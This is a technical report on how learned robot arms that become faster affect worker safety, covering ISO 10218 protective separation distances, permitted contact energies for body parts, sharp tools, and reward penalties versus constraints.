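At a similar speed-up, the speed prior gave a 24% lower peak speed and 52% less jerk. Much of the time it saves comes from removing pauses and hesitation, so it needs less extra speed elsewhere. Peak speed was still 73% higher than at the original pace, and jerk was almost four times as high.

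The prior sped up the steered arm by a factor of 1.28 in open space, but by 1.57 within 2 to 4 cm of a grasp or release. This difference matters for the bench arm because its release happens beside the worker's hands. Speeds that close to a grasp or release remain low, rising from roughly 0.10 to 0.16 m/s in the recordings, but a smoother trip overall could still be faster where contact is most likely.

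### Task time, peak speed and speed towards a person

A robot can finish sooner without ever moving faster, and it can move fast without approaching anyone. Its speed towards a person is

v × cos θ

where v is the speed of the nearest part of the robot and θ is the angle between its motion and the line to the person. At 2 m/s, a gripper heading straight for a worker approaches at 2 m/s. At an angle of 60° it approaches at 1 m/s, and at 90° it does not approach at all.

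Suppose the trip from the bin to the bench is 2 m long, and only the last half metre leads towards the worker. The arm as taught moves at 1 m/s and hesitates for one second before releasing the part. Ignoring the time needed to accelerate and brake, there are several ways to shorten this trip from 3 seconds to 2:

| Trip | Task time | Peak speed | Speed towards the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| As taught | 3 s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
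| Hesitation removed | 2 s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Speed doubled, hesitation kept | 2 s | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 m/s for 1.5 m, then 0.4 m/s | 2 s | 2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

A reward for short task times is the same for the last three trips, but the gripper approaches the worker faster only in the trip with the speed doubled throughout. The faster approach is the direct hazard because the arm needs more distance to stop and would hit the worker with more energy.

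Task time can fall sharply even when a robot's speed is capped. The controller on Lee and colleagues' real arm limited commands to about 0.26 m/s along each axis, and the arm still stacked cups in about half the time. People may also welcome a fast robot if it is moving out of their way. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), participants saw a robot that accelerated while avoiding them as more confident and smoother.

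Peak speed is still useful as a worst case, because the arm's speed towards a person cannot exceed it. A worker who leans into the arm's path can turn a harmless sideways motion into a direct approach within a fraction of a second. If the robot cannot detect where people are, it can only limit its overall speed.

### People in the experiments

None of the five main studies reports measuring the distance between the robot and a person, or lowering the robot's speed near one:

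| Study | Real robot | Change in pace | Person close to the robot | Reported limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues | Franka arm, five tasks | 2.13 times as fast on average | None reported | None reported |
| Lee and colleagues | Franka arm, three tasks | Cup stacking from 41.6 to 21.4 s | None reported | About 0.26 m/s along each axis |
| Nam and colleagues | Five-jointed arm, one task | 11.4 to 20.76 blocks a minute | Operator supplying blocks | None reported |
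| Yuan and colleagues | Two-armed ALOHA, three tasks | More than 2.4 times as fast | None reported | None reported |
| Moon and colleagues | Franka arm, five tasks | Cup stacking from 6.02 to 3.50 s | None reported | The arm's own joint limits |

Nam and colleagues' experiment is the most similar to the bench scenario. Whenever the arm grasped a block, an operator provided another, presumably by reaching onto the same table. The operator also gave the reward and ended the attempt if the arm did something dangerous, such as colliding hard with the table, a block or the box. Protection therefore depended on the operator's attention while the arm was learning to move faster. Moon and colleagues worked in a controlled laboratory and state that use near people would need additional safety validation.

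These studies show convincingly that learned robots can become much faster, but nobody measured how fast a robot would move towards a person. The way the methods choose speed gives little reassurance, because none of the six listed by Lee and colleagues uses a person's position. They use factors such as action variability, visual context and, for *SAIL* (2025), the complexity of the motion or the opening and closing of the gripper. The closest is *TempoVLA* (2026), in which a user or a separate vision-language model sets the speed while the robot works and could in principle take people into account.

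A robot that slows on command would be useful in a shared workspace. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) note in *FreeSpeed* that earlier research paid little attention to slowing down. Their method adjusts the pace of an existing policy without retraining it. It lengthens or shortens the planned steps, but stays closer to the original step length when the motion changes direction, as it often does during grasping and placing. On a real humanoid robot, the method preserved the success rate at average paces from about 0.4 to 1.75 times the original.

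However, the robot does not always work at the commanded pace. When Hu and colleagues commanded a fifth of the original pace, the robot worked at two fifths on average, because the method prioritizes task success over matching the commanded pace. A worker who relied on the commanded figure would be standing beside an arm that finished its tasks twice as fast as expected.

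## Safe distance and speed

The safe distance between a worker and a moving arm depends on how fast both can move and how quickly the arm can stop. The rules for calculating it come from ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, which appeared in a new edition in 2025.

### What ISO 10218 covers

The standard has two parts. Part 1 is for manufacturers and covers the robot alone. Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that turn a robot into a working installation. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) that a robot counts as partly completed machinery because it becomes a functional system only through integration. Part 1 therefore applies to the bench arm as sold, and Part 2 applies to the arm together with its gripper, the parts, the bench and the delivery program.

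The 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to work together but gave few details. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added them in 2016, and the new Part 2 incorporates most of them. Its formulas for the distance between people and robots are now in a normative annex, so complying with the standard requires using them. Compliance is itself optional in some places, although Hartmann and colleagues call the formulas binding. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, describes the standard as one voluntary means of meeting the European Union's machinery rules. Part 2 excludes service robots that the public can approach, so it would not have applied to the museum show in Xiangyang where a humanoid kicked a child.

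Part 2 refers to collaborative applications instead of "collaborative robots" because only a whole application can be validated as safe for collaboration. The same arm might carry a box of paper tissues past a worker in one factory and a hot metal bolt in another. The revised US standard discourages the word "cobot" for the same reason, according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*. An application includes the task program, so when a robot learns a new policy, the application can change even though the arm stays the same.

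### Building the protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. In a typical installation, a scanner monitors two zones. The robot slows down when someone enters the outer zone and stops when someone enters the inner one. The protective separation distance, which is the shortest distance to a person at which the robot can still stop in time, sets the size of the inner zone. It applies to every person in the workspace and every moving part of the robot, so a person may be too close to the arm's elbow even if the gripper is far away.

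If the robot brakes at a constant rate, the distance is

S = h × (t + v/a) + v × t + v²/(2a) + C + Z

where h is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, t is the robot's reaction time and a is its braking deceleration. C is the intrusion distance and Z is the measurement uncertainty.

The first term is the distance a person walks towards the arm while it reacts and brakes. If the sensors do not measure the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s, as Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021) note in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*. The bench arm as taught needs 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to brake from 1 m/s, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.848 m in those 0.53 s.

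During its reaction time, the arm keeps moving at 1 m/s and travels 0.1 m. It then slows steadily to rest, at an average of 0.5 m/s, and covers another 0.215 m. The three terms add up to about 1.16 m. Svarny and colleagues, whose laboratory arm supplied the stopping figures, got 1.17 m because they rounded each term first. The person's travel accounts for almost three quarters of the distance.

The intrusion distance is how far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. For example, fingertips can pass between two beams of a light curtain before the wider part of the hand interrupts one. Measurement uncertainty is the possible error in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses an intrusion distance of 0.08 m, with sensors that can detect a hand,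 and 0.02 m for each position error. These values would increase the bench arm's distance by 0.12 m, to 1.28 m.

The allowance added to the safe distance depends on what the sensor tracks. Svarny and colleagues used a camera system that located points such as the nose and wrist, so they had to add the distance from each point to the edge of the body part around it, and do the same for the robot. This raised the required distance to 1.28 m between the gripper and the nose, and 1.33 m between the gripper and the wrist.

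The speed, stopping time and stopping distance used in the formula also have to describe the same stop. Escaida Navarro and colleagues apply the formula to a UR10e arm that moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 0.004 s and stops in 0.1 s over 0.05 m. They calculate a safe distance of 0.236 m, before adding the allowances for intrusion and for error in the person's position. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 0.25 m, five times the stopping distance they use. Correcting this increases the safe distance to 0.436 m, almost twice their result.

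### What happens when the speed doubles

After learning from rewards, the bench arm makes the same trip at 2 m/s. Its brakes and reaction time have not changed, so it now takes 0.86 s to brake.

| Term | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the arm reacts | 0.160 m | 0.160 m |
| Person's travel while the arm brakes | 0.688 m | 1.376 m |
| Arm's travel while it reacts | 0.100 m | 0.200 m |
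| Arm's braking distance | 0.215 m | 0.860 m |
| Total before intrusion and uncertainty | 1.163 m | 2.596 m |

When the arm's speed doubles, the safe distance grows from about 1.16 m to 2.60 m, a factor of 2.2. Nearly half of the increase comes from the person walking for twice as long while the arm brakes, and the rest comes from the arm's travel. The arm's braking distance quadruples because it brakes for twice as long at twice the average speed. Only the 0.16 m that the person covers during the reaction time stays the same.

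Doubling the speed does not always more than double the distance. For this arm, the total is

S = 0.16 + 0.788v + 0.215v²

At low speeds, doubling the speed less than doubles the distance, because the constant 0.16 m outweighs the effect of the squared term. For example, going from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s raises the distance from 0.37 to 0.61 m. Doubling the speed more than doubles the distance once the starting speed exceeds about 0.6 m/s, which is below the speed at which the worker taught the arm.

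Learning can undo a safety measure that worked at installation. Suppose the integrator set the stopping distance at 1.16 m for an arm that moved at 1 m/s, and nobody changed it as the arm learned to move faster. A person walks in at 1.6 m/s, the scanner detects them at 1.16 m, and the arm brakes as hard as it can. It reaches the person after about a third of a second, still moving at 1.4 m/s. This happens even though every component works as designed, because the stopping distance was set for the arm's original speed.

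### From distance to permitted speed

The formula also works in reverse. If the distance to the person is known, solving for v gives the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in time:

v = √(h² + (at)² + 2a(S − C − Z)) − at − h

Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, with a single allowance for the uncertainty of the sensors. For the bench arm and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, it gives the following limits:

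| Distance to the person | Permitted speed | Permitted speed with 0.12 m for intrusion and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.11 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.39 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.86 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.26 m/s | 1.17 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.62 m/s | 1.54 m/s |
| 2.6 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.93 m/s |

A controller can use such limits to slow the arm gradually as someone comes closer. If the policy commands 2 m/s towards a worker 1 m away, the controller has to slow the arm to less than 1 m/s. The limit applies only to the arm's speed towards the person.

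### When people do not walk at 1.6 m/s

The assumed 1.6 m/s is a walking speed, and a hand can move faster. If a worker steps forward and reaches towards the arm at 2 m/s, the required distance rises to 1.38 m for the arm as taught and 2.98 m for the faster one. If the system still assumes 1.6 m/s, the arm as taught is moving at 0.23 m/s when the hand reaches it, and the faster one at 0.41 m/s. This is a pessimistic case, since a hand can keep up 2 m/s for more than a metre only if the body moves with it.

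Assuming a lower approach speed creates a larger error. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s, based on the size of the workspace. For the bench arm at 1 m/s, this assumption would cut the required distance from 1.16 to 0.74 m. A person who then walked in at 1.6 m/s would reach the arm while it was still moving at 0.53 m/s. A small workspace limits how far someone can walk, but it is weak evidence of how fast they can reach toward the arm.

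A stumble is harder to allow for because the person speeds up after the robot has begun to react. Suppose a worker standing still trips and accelerates towards the arm at 3 m/s². In the 0.53 s that the taught arm needs to stop, the worker covers 0.42 m, well within the 0.848 m in the standard calculation. Someone already walking at 1.6 m/s who tripped in the same way would cover 1.27 m and reach the arm before it stopped.

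The danger is greater if the system uses the person's measured speed instead of the fixed 1.6 m/s. When a worker stands still, the required distance for the taught arm shrinks to 0.315 m. If the worker trips at that distance, the arm is still moving at about 0.66 m/s when they collide, even if it begins to react the instant the worker trips. A system that relies on measured speed must therefore allow for how quickly people can accelerate. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) includes human acceleration in its prediction of the smallest distance.

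An arm that is moving away from a person still needs some distance, because a person walking behind it catches up once it begins to stop. If the arm moves directly away at 2 m/s, it travels 1.06 m before it comes to rest while the person covers 1.54 m, so they need to start at least 0.48 m apart. A learned policy can also turn the arm round at its next decision, which raises the required distance towards 2.60 m. The monitoring system therefore has to recalculate the distance throughout the motion.

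A worker at a bench is often already inside the safe distance, with both hands where the gripper will arrive. At half a metre the arm may still approach at 0.39 m/s, but within 0.16 m no speed is low enough, because a person can cover that distance before the arm begins to brake. Speed and separation monitoring alone therefore does not allow a moving gripper to place a part in someone's hand. The arm has to wait for the hand to withdraw, or the application needs a method that permits gentle contact.

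All these limits also assume the system detects the person in time. If a worker leans out from behind a shelf and the sensor first detects them half a metre from an arm moving at 2 m/s, the arm slows only to 1.9 m/s before it hits them.

### Needless stops and variable zones

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 75% of German integrators said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. The standard they named most often was ISO/TS 15066. Integrators have a commercial interest in faster robots, so the survey is better evidence that they are frustrated than that the standards are too cautious, but there are real reasons for their complaint.

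A fixed calculation of the separation distance can stop the robot unnecessarily because it treats everybody as if they were walking straight at it. A worker standing still at the next bench, 1.1 m from the taught arm, stops it just as someone rushing towards it would. Parma and colleagues attribute unnecessary halts to the assumption of constant human speed. The shape of the zone can also cause them. When Svarny and colleagues measured distance from the base of their arm, they had to add its full reach of 0.8 m to the 1.17 m separation distance, so a person 1.9 m from the base stopped the robot even if the gripper was on the far side. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, integrators also typically set one constant speed to suit the most restrictive collision possible at a workplace, which lengthens every cycle.

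The usual approach is to vary the protective zone. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* treats the protective distance as changing continuously with the speeds and directions of the person and the robot. Svarny and colleagues kept fixed thresholds but measured from the arm's moving parts and added a slower speed before the stop. Their robot slowed from 1 to 0.42 m/s when a person came within 1.33 m and stopped only at 0.60 m. Tonola and colleagues' planner estimates how much the robot would have to slow down near the person on each route, and takes a longer route if it would be quicker overall.

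These methods all make safety depend more on the sensors. If a camera loses sight of an arm or underestimates a person's speed, the robot may keep moving when it should stop. Bajrami and colleagues avoid this by keeping the camera out of the safety system. The existing laser scanner still protects the worker, while the camera records where people go over several shifts to help an engineer choose a better fixed zone.

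The choice is less obvious than it looks. A large zone permits a high speed, but people cross it often on their way somewhere else, and each crossing stops the robot. A small zone causes fewer stops but forces the robot to move more slowly, unless it can brake harder. The software distinguishes people working at the cell from passers-by, replays their recorded paths against each candidate zone and counts the stops that each zone would have caused. It then recommends the zone with the lowest value of

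cost of a stop × rate of stops + cost of slow running × (1 − permitted speed ÷ normal speed)

In one factory cell, the recommended distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. For the bench arm, such a change would lower the permitted speed from 1.44 to 1.22 m/s, before allowing for intrusion and uncertainty, so it would help only if it prevented enough stops. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across two cells at two companies. Bajrami and colleagues call their results indicative, and confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing the full data.

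The safety argument is stronger than the evidence on productivity. Each candidate zone has to satisfy the distance formula for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, so the robot still stops in time if someone walks where nobody walked during the recording. A camera error can lead to a poor recommendation, but an engineer reviews each recommendation before anything changes, and the scanner does not depend on the camera.

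Even so, no company beyond the first two agreed to try the system. Firms were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the zone before the robot enters service. That suits a robot with a constant speed, but the bench arm would become too fast for its zone within weeks unless something other than the policy capped its speed.

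## Permissible contact

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch a person but keeps the force, pressure or energy of the contact below set limits. These limits depend on which body part the robot touches, how long the contact lasts and whether the person can move away. This method lets a moving gripper place a part in someone's hand, which speed and separation monitoring does not.

### Impact, pressure and clamping

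When a gripper hits a hand, the force peaks within milliseconds. If the arm does not retreat, a lower force remains while the motors keep pushing. The force limit is therefore higher for the first half-second than for longer contact. For the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* gives limits of 280 N for the impact and 140 N afterwards, roughly the weight of 29 kg and 14 kg.

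In constrained contact, or clamping, the robot traps a body part against something else, such as the bench. In unconstrained contact, the struck body part can move away, which usually ends the contact before much sustained pressure builds. Clamping can also be brief, as when a gripper pins a finger to the bench and retreats after a fifth of a second.

The 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, handled brief clamping badly because it used the same two terms to describe both whether a person could move away and how long the contact lasted. It called contact "quasi-static" if the person could not move away, but elsewhere also required the pressure to last. Contact was "transient" if the person could move away or if it was brief. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, identified five ways to assess a brief clamping under these definitions. For one arm and a clamped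 hand, two of them gave permitted speeds of 0.28 and 1.25 m/s. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, explains the terms in the 2025 standard only by whether the person can get away, which would make a brief clamping quasi-static.

### Pain and injury

The limits come from experiments in which volunteers reported when contact with a blunt object began to hurt. The standard sets the limit for each part of the body at that point. It uses pain rather than injury because researchers can measure the onset of pain in volunteers but cannot deliberately injure them.

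Pain and injury are different outcomes, however. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which pain that subsides counts as no injury. The next levels are a skin cut that needs first aid, broken bones or damaged tendons, permanent injury, and death. A blunt object should cause pain before it causes any of these injuries, but a sharp one may not, because its edge concentrates the force. A force of 140 N over 1 cm² gives a pressure of 140 N/cm², but the same force over a tenth of that area gives 1,400 N/cm².

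Even for blunt contact, the limits are uncertain. Thumm and colleagues note that experimental results on pain vary widely. Kirschner and colleagues object that a risk assessment must consider how severe an injury could be, which a pain threshold does not measure. A pain threshold is still suitable where a worker may be bumped several times a shift, since few people would accept a job in which a robot regularly hurts them.

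### From a force limit to a speed limit

An integrator can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. If k is its stiffness, compressing it until the force reaches F stores an energy of F² ÷ 2k. The robot's reflected mass m_r and the effective mass of the body part m_h together act like a single mass

μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_r + 1/m_h)

If all the energy of the impact, ½μv², goes into compressing the spring, the peak force and the permitted speed are

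F = v × √(μk)

v = F_max ÷ √(μk)

A heavier robot has to move more slowly, and so does one that may touch a stiffer body part. Padding helps because it makes the contact softer. For an arm in protective skin, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* found that predictions were more accurate overall when they included the softness of the skin.

In clamping, the body part cannot move away, so the model treats m_h as infinite and μ equals the robot's reflected mass. The body then absorbs all of the arm's energy at the point of contact, ½m_r v², and the permitted speed for an energy limit E is

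v = √(2E ÷ m_r)

The following table applies this formula to the bench arm. Its reflected mass is 4.26 kg, which Thumm and colleagues calculated for their own arm in a collision test. The forces and stiffnesses in the table come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023), which takes them from the 2016 specification. The energy limits come from Thumm and colleagues, who took them from the final draft of the 2025 standard.

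| Body part | Limit on sustained force | Stiffness | Energy limit, blunt contact | Permitted speed of the bench arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 1.3 J | 0.78 m/s |
| Upper arm | 150 N | 30 N/mm | 1.5 J | 0.84 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |

The energy limits correspond to forces about twice the sustained ones because they apply to the impact. The hand and chest have the same force limit, but the chest is softer and can absorb about three times as much energy before reaching it.

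When the worker taught the bench arm, it moved at 1 m/s and carried 2.13 J, already over four times the limit for the hand and above even the limit for the chest. Learning increased its speed to 2 m/s. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the arm then carried 8.52 J, 17 times the hand limit.

The permitted speeds are cautious for a hand that is free to move. The hand has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg, so the arm pushes it away before transferring most of its energy. With a force limit of 280 N, the two-mass formula permits 1.41 m/s for a free hand and 0.50 m/s for a clamped one. Using the higher speed where the bench could trap the hand would be dangerous. Kirschner and colleagues made the same calculation for four commercial arms and got speeds of about 1.25 m/s. They did not run the tests because they expected the force on a clamped hand to exceed their gauge's 500 N limit.

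The formulas also apply to the speed at which the robot and person approach each other. Thumm and colleagues assume that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. If a free hand moving at 1 m/s meets the bench arm moving at 0.48 m/s, the energy available in the collision is 0.58 J, which exceeds the limit even though the arm kept to its permitted speed.

An arm has to be moving slowly before it touches anyone, because the impact is too quick for it to detect the contact and stop. At 1 m/s, the bench arm compresses a clamped hand by 3.7 mm and the force reaches 280 N in about 4 milliseconds, while the arm's reaction time is 100 milliseconds. A fast reaction shortens the sustained pressure but does not reduce the first peak, which is 565 N in the spring model.

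The arm could always move at 0.48 m/s, but a 2 m trip would then take more than four seconds instead of one. It could instead slow down only when someone is near. From 2 m/s, it travels 1.01 m while it reacts and slows to 0.48 m/s, compared with 1.06 m for a complete stop. Permitting contact lets the arm keep working beside a person's hand, but it still has to detect the hand from almost as far away as if it had to stop.

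### Which mass to use

Researchers disagree about how to estimate the robot's mass. The 2016 specification takes half the mass of all the moving parts and adds the full mass of the load. This needs only a few figures from the manufacturer, but gives the same result for every posture and direction. The reflected mass takes both into account:

m_r = 1 ÷ (uᵀ J B⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of the impact, B describes how the arm's mass resists the motion of its joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The calculation needs a detailed model of the arm, which manufacturers do not always publish.

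The choice between the half-mass rule and the reflected mass greatly affects the permitted speed. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts counts as 10 kg under the half-mass rule, which permits 0.31 m/s for the hand. With a reflected mass of 4.26 kg, the same arm may move at 0.48 m/s. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi call the half-mass rule conservative, while Thumm and colleagues consider it incorrect and favour the reflected mass. The rule is not always conservative, because when an arm is almost straight, its reflected mass along its own length can far exceed half its total mass.

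Measurements by Kirschner and colleagues do not give either side much support. They drove four commercial arms into a gauge that imitates a clamped hand, at the speeds the formula permitted. If the calculation were accurate, the force would have been 280 N each time. The half-mass rule treated a Franka arm as 5.54 kg and permitted 0.40 m/s, and the gauge recorded 289 N at one position and 228 N at another. Using the arm's reflected mass of 2.9 kg raised the permitted speed to 0.55 m/s and the forces to 413 and 347 N.

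The half-mass rule is still flawed because it ignores posture, which clearly matters. A Techman arm produced 427 N at one position and 292 N at the other, at the same speed and with the same estimated mass. The reflected mass describes the arm better, but the formula leaves out what the arm does after contact, such as how quickly it detects the collision and how far it travels while braking. The team could test the reflected mass on only one arm because they lacked full models of the others.

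Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring the forces instead of calculating them. Finding a safe speed took them about 52 minutes for each combination of contact position and body part, so three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours. An integrator would have to repeat this work after each change to the application. For the bench arm, 0.48 m/s is a sensible speed for a first measurement, but contact at that speed may still be unsafe.

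Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's controller makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which would permit a higher speed. They compared it with standard controllers in simulations of two arms. On a real arm, it could reduce the first peak only if it responded within the few milliseconds the peak takes to develop.

### Sharp objects

The pain experiments behind the standard used contact areas of at least 1 cm². In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights of up to 8 kg on pig dew claws and chicken drumsticks to find out what sharper objects do to a clamped hand. Dew claws are the small toes at the back of a pig's foot, which resemble human fingers. The weights ended in a metal wedge, a sheet 1.5 mm thick or the corner of a tetrahedron (which the team calls an edge).

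The corner cut pig skin at an average of 496 N, but the forces varied by ±391 N, so some cuts probably occurred below the standard's 280 N limit for a hand. All three shapes cut chicken skin at averages between 78 and 94 N, well below the limit. Chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand, and heat treatment during slaughter makes pig skin tougher, so the force needed to cut human skin may lie between the two.

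These results show that the force limit alone does not prevent cuts. The standard also limits pressure, and a contact within the force limit could still exceed the permitted pressure. IBF Solutions considers the pressure limits particularly important for sharp edges. But Kirschner and colleagues point out that the standard's data do not cover edged or pointed objects, and integrators would need precise models of the contact to apply the pressure limits.

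The team that ran the drop tests also showed that an arm can handle sharp objects safely if it moves slowly enough. They put the arm in a posture with a reflected mass of 1.5 kg and drove a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s into dew claws held against a wall. The screwdriver struck bone 16 times without cutting the skin. The edge of a circuit board, moving at 0.2 m/s with a reflected mass of 1.92 kg, left 13 imprints but no cuts.

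### How much more a free hand tolerates

Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied free contact in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* by swinging a pendulum that represented the robot into another that carried part of a pig's foot. They ran 720 tests with robot masses of about 3 to 9 kg. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the corner cut the skin in more than half of the tests. Below 0.5 m/s, the sheet and wedge caused no cuts. The corner caused cuts at these speeds only when the struck pendulum had the mass of a whole arm, in 17% of tests.

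The 2026 study repeated the experiment with slanting blows, which are common when a tool brushes past a hand. Across 1,080 tests, 19% of blows at 70° caused an injury, compared with 11% at 45°. A slanting blow needed more than twice the energy of a perpendicular one to cause an injury, so a perpendicular blow is the right basis for a cautious limit.

Thumm and colleagues write that critical skin injuries occur at 5 to 20 times higher impact speeds in free contact than in clamping, and cite the 720 pendulum tests. Kirschner and colleagues make a weaker claim about the same tests, writing that the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than double those in clamping. Thumm and colleagues' own energy limits for the hand suggest a ratio between these figures:

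| Object | Clamped hand | Bench arm's speed | Free hand | Bench arm's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Sharp corner | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |

For sharp objects, a free hand tolerates impacts with 8 to 40 times as much energy as a clamped one, but only about three to six times the speed. The range of 5 to 20 therefore overstates the difference in speed for two of the three shapes. The evidence that clamping is worse is strong, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the experiments used different machines and repeated each condition only a few times.

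The table also allows a wedge to strike a free hand twice as fast as a blunt surface. The blunt limit is based on the onset of pain, while the other limits for a free hand are based on cuts in dead tissue, which cannot feel pain or reliably show bruises. To prevent both pain and cuts, an integrator should use the lower limit, so the bench arm should not exceed 0.48 m/s with any of these objects.

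### The 0.25 m/s rule

According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of the 2025 standard includes a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. A single speed limit would be much simpler than a table of energies, but they argue that this one does not protect people from heavy robots or sharp objects.

According to an extract published by IBF Solutions, Part 2 of ISO 10218 requires every application to have a reduced-speed function, with a speed setting that "shall be no greater than 250 mm/s". This limits the setting but does not establish that contact at that speed is harmless. Separate limits on force and pressure address injury from contact. ANSI, the US standards body, lists manual reduced speed among the operating modes in Part 1, and KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* describes it as the mode for teaching the robot.

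At 0.25 m/s the bench arm carries 0.13 J, which is well within the limit for a blunt touch on the hand but exceeds the 0.11 J limit for the face. At that speed, an arm's reflected mass must be below about 3.5 kg to meet the face limit, and below 0.64 kg to meet the limit for a hand clamped by a sharp corner. The second figure is less than half the reflected mass that Kirschner and colleagues achieved by choosing a favourable posture. In their drop tests, sharp objects easily cut clamped skin at 0.25 m/s and above.

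### When the robot picks up a sharper tool

Suppose the bench arm has learned to deliver plastic housings with rounded surfaces, and the integrator has limited it to 0.48 m/s near the worker's hands. The worker then demonstrates how to fetch a screwdriver, and under the learned policy the arm carries the screwdriver along the same path at the same speed. If the tip pins a finger to the bench, the arm delivers 0.49 J, which is just within the limit for the housing but almost 25 times the 0.02 J limit for a sharp corner.

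Kirschner and colleagues treat a crosshead screwdriver as a sharp corner, although its bevelled edges should cut less. To meet the limit for a sharp corner, the bench arm would have to slow to 0.10 m/s wherever it could trap a hand. The last 10 cm of the delivery would then take 1 second instead of 0.2. Unless the reward accounts for contact force, the faster delivery earns a higher reward.

The screwdriver's weight matters much less than its shape. Adding 0.5 kg to the reflected mass lowers the permitted speed by only about 5%. Posture has a larger effect. In a posture with a reflected mass of 1.5 kg, the arm could approach with the same tip at 0.16 m/s. But a policy that learns to save time may use a quicker posture with a higher reflected mass, which would lower the permitted speed even with the same tool.

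The integrator could have the arm carry the screwdriver with its tip covered, or design the bench so that the arm cannot trap a hand there. The limit for a sharp corner in free contact is 0.42 m/s, so the arm would need to slow down only slightly. A controller can also check whether clamping is possible, as Thumm and colleagues' does, but it still needs information about how sharp the object is. If it cannot distinguish a screwdriver from a plastic housing, it has to apply the limit for the sharpest object the policy might pick up.

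## Penalties and constraints during training

The bench arm should not exceed 0.48 m/s where it could trap the worker's hand. Developers can try to teach it that limit in two ways. A penalty subtracts points at a fixed rate when the arm does something unsafe, so the arm can still raise its score by moving too fast if the extra speed earns more points than the penalty removes. A constraint limits the expected amount of unsafe behaviour separately from the reward.

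### A price or a cap

Suppose a robot arm can take three paths past a worker, and the developers score each path by the number of deliveries per hour, minus w points for every near miss.

| Path | Deliveries an hour | Near misses an hour | Score at w = 3 | Score at w = 4 | Score at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 105 | 2 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Fast | 120 | 5 | 105 | 100 | 95 |

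The fast path is the best choice when the penalty w is below 4, and the slow path is the best choice when w is above 4. No value of w makes the medium path the best choice. If near misses are instead limited to three an hour, the fast path is ruled out and the medium path is the best single path that remains.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that a fixed penalty can miss the right solution in this way whatever its size. They also argue that penalties make a safety requirement easy to weaken without anyone noticing. Lowering w relaxes the requirement but looks like software tuning, whereas raising a cap from three near misses to five is plainly a change to the requirement. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, such as smooth motion.

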